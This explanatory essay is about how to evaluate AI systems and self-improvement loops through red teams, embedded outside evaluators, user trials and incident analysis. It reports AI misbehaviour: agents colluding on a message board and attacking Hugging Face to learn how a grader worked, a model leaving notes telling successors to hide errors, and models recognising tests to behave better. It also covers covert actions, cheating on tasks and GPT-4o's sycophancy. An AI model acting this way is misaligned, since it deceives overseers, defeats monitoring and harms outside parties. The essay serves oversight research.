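Some loops produce research, which no test suite can score, but an expert can look for reasons why its conclusions are wrong. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) arranged such a review in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and separate computing time for experiments. The original authors, who had worked on the same questions for months, then graded its paper as conference reviewers would.

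They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but had drawn conclusions that their evidence didn't support. One agent studied how to detect a change in the data given to a model for tables of figures. It tried six statistics based on the model's internal workings, found that none helped, and concluded that no internal signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". A developer who treats a clean red-team report as proof of safety makes the same mistake.

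The agents also had their own AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But it listed fatal objections alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Another AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports. Since both papers were poor, the experiment can't show whether the stricter AI reviewers recognise quality or reject everything. Testing them on strong papers too would help settle this.

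Two papers are a small sample. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, had similar faults, so the result doesn't depend on one model. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Future studies could reduce this bias by mixing the agents' papers with unlabelled human work on the same question.

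Ordinary blind peer review avoids some of this bias but is much noisier. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer could also submit many machine-written papers and announce only the accepted ones.

### What happens to the findings after a fix

A developer should fix what the red team finds, but the fixed failures become development data. Suppose the team hands over 20 bug reports that make the agent delete files, and the loop changes the harness until all 20 are harmless. The new harness may have removed the cause, or it may just recognise the wording of those 20 reports. The developer can't tell which by running the same reports again.

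The team could instead hand over 12 of the reports and hold back eight. If the new harness handles all 12 and seven of the eight, the fix probably addresses the underlying cause. If it handles all 12 but only two of the eight, the loop has mostly learned the examples it was given. The eight can be used as a test only once, because revising the harness based on them would make them development data too. Holding back findings is reasonable only before release, while no customer is exposed to the failure.

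Automated loops can also train directly against tests for failure, as Claude did in the safety-training experiment Anthropic announced in *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. Because this training aims to raise scores on those tests, evidence of a wider improvement has to come from other tests.

Some developers may also train an automated red team alongside the system, so that each new defence is tested against new attacks. This can produce gains. Nasr and colleagues describe earlier work on image recognition in which models became meaningfully robust only when new attacks were generated during training, and only against those kinds of attack.

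A red team trained in this way can have the same blind spots as the system. If both use the same underlying model, the attacker may never produce an attack that the defender can't already handle. And if one model judge scores every attack, a kind of harm that the judge doesn't detect earns the attacker no reward and gives the defender nothing to correct, so both will look better over time while the harm remains.

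Using several models doesn't guarantee that one of them will find a given fault. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) used five models to look for known faults in a biology benchmark. The models differed widely in how many faults they found, but all five missed an ambiguous definition of a ratio, even when given summaries of how agents had attempted the tasks.

The developer needs a fresh team to claim that the system has become safer in general, and not only that it resists the attacks already found. It also needs one when the agent gets new tools or permissions, because the old team's clean result doesn't cover them, and when the old team has gone a long time without findings but still misses planted flaws. The new team should have had no part in finding or fixing the earlier failures, and at least some of its members, models and graders should differ from those used in development.

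The new team still needs to know how the defences work, since an attacker may find out. It should see the earlier findings only after its own first search, so that they don't narrow what it tries. Meanwhile, the old team can check the fixes, where its experience helps.

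## What can outside evaluators establish, and what access do they need?

Even a fresh red team works for the developer if the developer hires it, sets its task and decides who sees the result. An outside evaluator should be free of that control. Outside evaluators are mainly useful for checking claims that the public can't, such as a company's claim that its models have never tried to evade monitoring inside the company.

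Outsiders rarely know a system as well as the people who built it, so the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats third-party assessment as an addition to internal testing, not a replacement. Outsiders can bring different methods and specialised skills. Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, points out that an outsider can also examine confidential training records and publish only its conclusion. The public then learns whether the records support a claim without learning the company's secrets.

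### How independence can fail

The developer of the bug-fixing agent may already check whether each new harness weakens test files. An outside evaluator might check for a problem the developer never considered, such as whether the agent leaves misleading notes for its later versions. The evaluator earns nothing extra if the new harness goes on sale, and it can publish an unfavorable result.

Each of these advantages depends on the agreement between the evaluator and the developer. If the contract lists the questions, the evaluator can't investigate unexpected findings. If the evaluator's income depends on being invited back, it has a reason to be lenient. And if the developer can block publication, it can hire several evaluators and publish only the favourable reports. Announcing every assessment in advance makes this harder, because readers will notice when a report doesn't appear.

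Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators have to protect their held-out test sets, just as developers have to protect their models. Hidden bugs, like private benchmarks, may not stay hidden if they are run on the developer's computers.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before the findings are published. This protects users, but the published report then describes the system as it was before the fixes. The evaluator has to test the fixes separately before anyone can claim that they worked.

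### The case against testing only the final version

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this is not enough.

First, a model can do harm inside the company long before release, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. An improvement loop makes this more likely to matter, because every version runs on the developer's computers. An evaluator who sees only the harness from round 50 learns little about what the previous 49 versions did. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes an example that OpenAI published. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors from users.

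Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to warnings. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to code, documentation and some technical staff, and found several new weaknesses. Testing the model alone would not have revealed these weaknesses.

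That review also shows how quickly such evidence becomes outdated. The researchers assessed the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Apollo's third reason is that models may recognise a test and behave better during it. Apollo had a stake in the argument, because it was working to become an embedded evaluator, one whose staff work inside the company. Not every company had waited until the end to allow outside testing, and OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4.

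A single early test wouldn't solve the problem either. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes testing at intervals, for example when a model exceeds the best previous scores or gains new tools. The developer of the bug-fixing agent could request a new outside test whenever the loop changes the agent's permissions or its underlying model. Small wording changes could wait until the next test.

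### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adjust its behaviour. Apollo Research warns that a model that has this ability and can also deceive could appear harmless in tests and then act differently in real use.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports evaluation awareness rates of 1% to 2% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Some models searched for the grading program and reasoned about what the grader would reward. These figures come from different models and are about a year old, so they aren't a reliable estimate for current systems. The true rate could also be higher if researchers count only the cases where a model puts its recognition into words.

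A simple model shows how this affects a clean result. Suppose an agent recognises a share *r* of its tests and always behaves well in those. In the others it misbehaves at its normal rate *m*. Then:

observed rate of misbehaviour = (1 − *r*) × *m*

Only tests that the agent does not recognise as tests provide evidence about its normal behaviour. If the agent recognises 20.6% of 300 clean tests, about 238 count, and the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 1.3% instead of 1%. If it recognises 90%, only 30 count and the bound rises to about 10%. This calculation assumes that recognition is spread evenly across the tests. If the agent mainly recognises tests of serious misconduct, 300 clean tests may provide almost no evidence about serious misconduct.

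An improvement loop can make matters worse by selecting for agents that recognise tests. Suppose an agent misbehaves 10% of the time in normal use but never when it recognises a test. If the share of tests it recognises rises from 20% to 80%, its observed rate of misbehaviour falls from 8% to 2%. A loop that rewards low observed rates will promote the new version although it is no safer.

OpenAI faced this difficulty when it trained two models to reason about rules against deception before acting. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI warns that the models may have become better at recognising tests. Under the simple model above, recognition alone could explain o3's whole improvement only if the trained model recognised at least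 97% of the tests, but a smaller increase in recognition could explain part of it.

Researchers can look for this effect by changing a model's awareness that it is being tested. Hobbhahn reports that covert behaviour increased when researchers removed this awareness and decreased when they added it. Such experiments are one reason evaluators ask to do more than send a model questions. They may need to read its unedited reasoning, alter its internal state or compare versions from different stages of training.

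### What OpenAI's agreements allow

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Six days after Altman's pledge, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out what would make such work credible. More than 100 people signed it, including staff of METR and the nonprofit research lab Transluce, both of which stood to gain from better access.

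The letter has five conditions:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control. They have no other significant business with the company, and their pay doesn't depend on what they find.
2. Several organisations examine different risks and can report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject to time-limited redaction for a few specific reasons such as security. They can also speak directly to the company's board.
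4. The company can't retaliate against unflattering findings, and the evaluators' funding doesn't end because of them.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff. Exceptions protect the data of customers and other third parties.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Three sources together describe the scope of each agreement: Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's announcement at length; Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026); and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

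| Assessor | Question | Main access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Do models covertly work against OpenAI, and would its safeguards notice? | Selected public and unreleased models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Two reports, with redaction of confidential details |
| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce misbehaviour that its tests missed? | Model versions from that run, records of their attempts and monitoring records | Findings, after redaction |
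| Transluce (six weeks) | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | A handful of models with their unedited reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts | One report, with nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training? | OpenAI's internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

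The agreements partly meet the second condition, since they involve four organisations. But the organisations mostly have different questions and materials, so one assessor will seldom be able to confirm or contradict another. If two teams separately assessed the same training run, readers would have some idea of how much the result depends on who did the work.

Access falls well short of the fifth condition. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo can speak only to staff whom OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if another employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says none of the assessors can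 read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

How much incomplete access matters depends on the claim. One of the claims Apollo will assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Suppose five transcripts out of a large number contain such an attempt. An assessor who reads a random fifth of the transcripts will miss all five about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), even if it recognises every attempt it sees. If OpenAI chooses which fifth to hand over, the assessor can't calculate this probability. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo covers only specified models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable.

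Conversations with staff matter because employees know where problems are likely to be. Apollo can publish information from these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. An employee's tip can still lead to a publishable finding if Apollo has access to records that prove it.

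The publication rules are a mixed success. Apollo and Transluce can tell readers when redactions affected their conclusions, but METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from the summary of their summer review. Transluce will also give its full report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can raise concerns with it directly, much as the letter's third condition requires.

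Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though harm during internal use was one of Apollo's main reasons for putting evaluators inside companies. If Transluce finds a serious fault in such a model, the committee will learn of it from Transluce's report, but the public won't.

METR has more freedom to choose its questions because it can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader scope, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

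Goodfire's work is closer to development than to an audit, because OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to debug training and improve the model. This may well make the models safer, but someone else has to test the result to show that it did.

### Reasons for the limits, and objections to them

OpenAI argues that public reports from independent assessors give people a clearer view of how AI companies manage risk, and that access to its internal resources helps assessors find failures it had not anticipated. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI also links its outside assessment programme to its commitments under a White House accord. But CNA reports that AI companies worry evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. OpenAI told NPR, whose report Boise State Public Radio carried, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and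 that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and can give each of them different terms. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it isn't neutral, but the assessors' own statements confirm most of the restrictions it lists. Mowshowitz approves of the choice of assessors and considers their questions valuable, but concludes that the programme does not fulfil Altman's promise.

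The same disagreement arose after OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, who then said they feared the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators. When the November terms came out, he called the promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI responds to such criticism by saying that this is a first phase and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

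The published terms support the former employees' claims about the access OpenAI has granted so far, but they don't show why it granted less than Altman had promised. Later agreements will show whether the limits are temporary. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but haven't settled the details. Meanwhile, Transluce will publish which requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined, so readers can judge how the company used its discretion.

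### Who pays the evaluator

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and workspace. Refusing payment removes one reason to please the company, but another remains because OpenAI decides whether Transluce can return. OpenAI also approves each Transluce staff member, screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This screening is reasonable, but OpenAI could also use it to exclude critics. Publishing the reasons for each refusal would make that easier to spot.

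Goodfire has a different tie to AI developers, as a possible acquisition. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that might one day sell itself to the developer it assesses has more to lose from an unfavorable report than a nonprofit does.

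Anthropic chose Accenture, a commercial consultancy, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture will do the work through Faculty, its specialist AI business, and that Anthropic will pay for it directly. The two companies have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, which appears to break the letter's rule against other significant business with the company. Anthropic is discussing further pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

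Anthropic says its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, including observing training and speaking with staff. On paper, this is broader access than OpenAI offers, but Anthropic's evaluator has closer commercial ties to the company than OpenAI's evaluators do, apart from Goodfire. An audit needs both independence and access. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest grading an arrangement by its weakest feature, and by that standard neither company's does well.

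Funding from a source the developer can't influence would help. The letter's signatories want funding that continues after an unflattering report. Even with such funding, the company can refuse the next visit if the programme is voluntary.

### Independent evaluators with unreliable measures

An evaluator with good access and no conflict of interest can still lack a measure that works. METR is known for measuring a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating.

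Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of the same length. It solves 30 honestly, cheats on 40 and fails 30. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30%. Leaving out the 40 tasks where it cheated gives 50% (30 of 60), and counting them as successes gives 70%. So, depending on how cheating is scored, the same results could put this task length above, at or below the model's time horizon.

None of the three ways to score tasks on which a model cheats is clearly right, because cheating doesn't show whether the model can do the task. Leaving those tasks out also changes the test, since the model may cheat mostly on the hard ones. The highest of METR's three figures is about 24 times the lowest, so a developer could report a large gain or loss between two rounds of a loop just by changing the scoring rule. The rule therefore has to stay the same across rounds, and the evaluator should also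 publish the result under each reasonable alternative.

Capability scores also depend on the harness, as Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. An outside evaluator with limited time may therefore never find the setup in which a dangerous ability appears.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company, was short of time and staff. The three outside researchers had six days on site, according to Mother Jones, and left much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". An evaluator that relies on AI in this way may miss some of the same things as the system under review, so it should have people check a sample of the material its agents dismissed.

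Some tests of deception also have weak designs. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 report in which AISI criticised such tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions. Researchers who build these tests reply that extreme scenarios show what a model might do, even if they don't show how often. That is a fair reason to use the tests as warnings, but comparing two versions of a system requires a control condition and a measure of how often each version deceives.

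A faulty test environment can affect several companies at once. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* discusses an evaluation by the security firm Irregular in which a supposedly isolated environment could reach the internet. Irregular traced its customers' public disclosures to the same problem in one scenario. Agreement between companies' results is weak confirmation when they all used the same evaluator's setup. Evaluators should record the exact configuration of every run so they can later tell clients which results a fault affected.

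### A result that bears on release

AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra produced evidence that could affect a decision about release. In a full simulation, and without being asked, a pre-release version of the model carried out a supply-chain attack (compromising software that others rely on) against targets outside its assigned task. It did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

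AISI ran these tests with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, so the 29.2% rate is more relevant to what the model might do if those filters failed than to what customers should expect. The comparison with Sol is especially useful for checking claims of improvement. Astra scored far higher than Sol on ARC-AGI-3 but did worse on AISI's tests, which a developer that looked only at capability benchmarks would have missed.

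The results became public on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began to release Astra. Customers who adopted the model in the first weeks couldn't take them into account. OpenAI could have done so only if AISI had shared them privately before the release.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute the developer's specific safety claims. For the bug-fixing agent, the developer could claim that the agent acts outside its assigned task no more often with the new harness than with the current one, and agree in advance not to release the new harness if the evaluator finds otherwise.

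## What do users and incidents reveal that tests miss?

Tests, including those by outside evaluators, take place under conditions that somebody chose. Customers can expose faults that no benchmark covers, because they bring requests that nobody thought to test and live with the results for months. Their experience is also harder to interpret than test results, because they change how they use a product and notice only some of what goes wrong.

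### What users like, do and achieve

A customer of the bug-fixing agent can give a patch a thumbs-up, merge it into their software, and find out a month later whether the bug has stayed fixed. The rating is what the customer says they like, the merge is what they do, and the lasting fix is what they achieve. The three can move in different directions, as in this invented example:

| For every 100 patches | Old harness | New harness |
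|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up from the customer | 70 | 85 |
| Merged by the customer | 60 | 75 |
| Bug still fixed after 30 days | 52 | 50 |

Perhaps the new harness writes more convincing explanations, so customers merge patches they would previously have checked. A loop guided by ratings or merges would promote this harness, even though customers end up with slightly fewer working fixes.

Ratings arrive within seconds, but only some users give them, and a pleasant tone can raise them. A team has to decide to merge a change, but a busy team may do so without reading it. Lasting fixes are closest to what the customer wants, but they take a month to measure, and other changes to the customer's software can affect them.

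### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The update had made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

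The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used to train the model. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment that removes one change at a time.

Before release, the automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which compares the responses of users given the new version with those of users on the old one. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. Despite these comments, OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users.

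OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. The company had just started using the same kind of feedback as a training reward, so the test was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to please raters. In terms of the earlier formula, the audit shared the development signal's bias.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and internal signals over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

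OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat behavioural faults as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates. Volunteers may differ from ordinary users, so early testing is better suited to finding faults than to estimating how common they are.

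The testers were right this time, but OpenAI doesn't say how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. A developer who wants to give testers' impressions a fixed weight should record them before every release and later compare them with what happened.

### Twice as many pull requests

Counting what people do avoids flattering ratings, but activity can grow much faster than results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 to double engineers' output with AI within a year. The measure of output was merged pull requests, proposed code changes that a project has accepted.

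He et al. had records for 802 developers. Among the 564 with at least three active months, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. Part of that rise came from changes across the whole company. The researchers compared each developer with their own earlier work and with coworkers in the same month, and estimate that AI use multiplied output by 1.46. They are more certain that AI use raised output than they are of the amount, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

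Human code review became less common at the same time. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. If these figures cover the same period, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. A merge in 2026 was therefore weaker evidence than one in 2025 that a person had examined the code.

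The code didn't obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss faults nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain.

AI-assisted work doesn't always get less review, either. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from 224 organisations and finds that people typically reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for much of it.

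In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the effect closer to the customer. They took a large group of GitHub developers who had adopted AI tools and matched each one with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows their estimates for developers who use all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

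| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A 180% rise in commits came with a 30% rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. Each release may contain more improvements than before, so useful software may have grown by more than 30%. But the researchers also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, with no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them.

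The same caution applies to AI companies' figures about themselves. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research. He still calculates that coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the new code is as good and concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. Epoch AI notes that engineers without AI would have built less or built something different, so the time people would have needed to write the same code overstates the time saved.

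### A trial that lost its comparison group

Developers can also misjudge how much AI helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (METR, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

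That result describes tools from early 2025 and is weak evidence about current ones. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI now shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers (95% range: 38% faster to 9% slower) and by 4% for the new ones (15% faster to 9% slower). Both ranges include the possibility of no effect.

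METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger but cannot say by how much. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have kept people away.

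Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's guesses about how their work would have gone without AI. In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. The difference makes sense if people use AI for tasks that it does quickly but that weren't worth doing before. METR also examined seven people who claimed a tenfold gain in value on at least two questions. It could inspect the work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

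### Releasing to some customers first

The developer of the bug-fixing agent can measure results in real use by releasing a new harness in stages:

1. Before the release, choose one outcome that matters, such as the share of merged patches that still work after 30 days, and a level of harm that will stop the release.
2. Let chance assign some customers to the new harness and an equal number to a comparison group that keeps the old one.
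3. Compare the two groups over the same weeks. If the results are acceptable, give the new harness to more customers.
4. Keep a small group on the old harness for some time after the general release, to catch effects that develop slowly.

The groups have to run at the same time because a before-and-after comparison can't separate the new version's effect from everything else that changed. He and colleagues tried to measure the effect of three new models by looking for jumps in output after each release date. As a check, they added a fictitious release in August 2025, when no new model came out. It appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones because AI use was rising throughout.

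Staged releases need many customers. If about 80% of patches last for 30 days and each group has 1,000 patches, chance alone can produce a difference of about 3.5 percentage points between equally good harnesses. Reducing that to one point requires about 12,000 patches per group. It requires more if each customer supplies several patches, because one customer's bugs tend to be alike.

Rare harms are even harder to detect, as the 3/*n* rule shows. If the new harness deletes a customer's files once in 10,000 patches, a trial with 1,000 patches has only about a 10% chance of including a deletion. After the general release, at 100,000 patches a month, about ten customers a month would lose files. Some harms also take longer to appear than any trial lasts. Code that works today may be too tangled to change next year, and people who rely on a flattering chatbot may give it good ratings for months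 before they regret its advice.

A trial can also mislead if it counts only the customers who stay. Suppose 1,000 customers try the new harness and 640 are satisfied, while 200 of the others cancel. Satisfaction is 80% among the 800 who remain, but 64% among all 1,000. If the old harness satisfies 70% of its 1,000 customers and nobody cancels, the new one looks ten points better when it is actually six points worse. The developer should count everyone randomly assigned to each group and treat cancellation as an outcome. METR's second trial had a related problem, because people stayed away before it started.

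A successful trial can make the next one less reliable. Once the loop uses the 30-day results to guide its proposals, it may learn to write patches that last 30 days but fail on day 40. Later versions should be tested on an outcome the loop hasn't used, such as failures after six months, and ideally on customers whose results never reach it.

### What an incident can prove

An incident is a harmful or nearly harmful event in real operation. Like a red team's finding, it shows that something can happen but not how often, and even a count of incidents isn't a rate:

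recorded incidents = number of uses × rate of harm × share that someone notices and reports

Suppose customers report three lost folders one quarter and six the next. If use tripled, the rate of loss per use fell by a third. If use stayed the same but customers became twice as likely to report a loss, the rate didn't change. Developers usually know roughly how much people use a product, but they rarely know what share of its failures get reported. Legal duties to report incidents can raise that share, which makes the product's record look worse even if the product is no more dangerous.

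The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how late detection can come. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers, but the company didn't know which model was responsible (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later, after a security alert about something else they had done (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

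The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI had meant them to work separately and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up, and that about 700 joined the attack.

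OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but dividing 700 by that number doesn't give a useful failure rate. The agents recruited and influenced one another, so the 700 are closer to one outbreak than to 700 separate failures. No one knows how many similar events have gone unnoticed elsewhere.

### What testing had missed

OpenAI had tested the barriers around its agents, but the agents got past them through flaws nobody had known about. ExploitGym was designed to score individual agents on individual tasks, while the danger came from many agents sharing what they found. Some agents risked failing their own task so that the group could learn something.

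The 898 tasks included 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and some of those were impossible. Of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from those 198. An impossible task lowers a benchmark score slightly, but here it also gave persistent agents a reason to look for other ways to pass.

Earlier signs had appeared in May, when agents first left messages for one another during training. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity later that month. The people who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

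OpenAI also hadn't applied its usual safeguards to the test. It says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI used hindsight from this incident to improve its monitoring, which may partly explain the system's success on the same records, so a different incident would be a fairer test.

### Why the agents cared about the grader

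After studying about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the answers without solving the tasks. Early reports, including Fortune (2026) in July, had said the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass.

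The agents had concluded from public material about ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the agents spent days trying to get round a rule that didn't exist. OpenAI says this didn't improve their scores. The agents also had other motives, including the search for specific solutions, but Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that learning about the scorer was the most common reason agents gave in their reasoning for joining.

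When developers use an external standard in an improvement loop, they often hide the grader so that the agent will concentrate on the task. A capable agent may instead guess how the grader works and act on that guess, even if it is wrong. The result then depends partly on what the agent believes about the test, and a developer who looks only at the score will miss behaviour that doesn't raise it.

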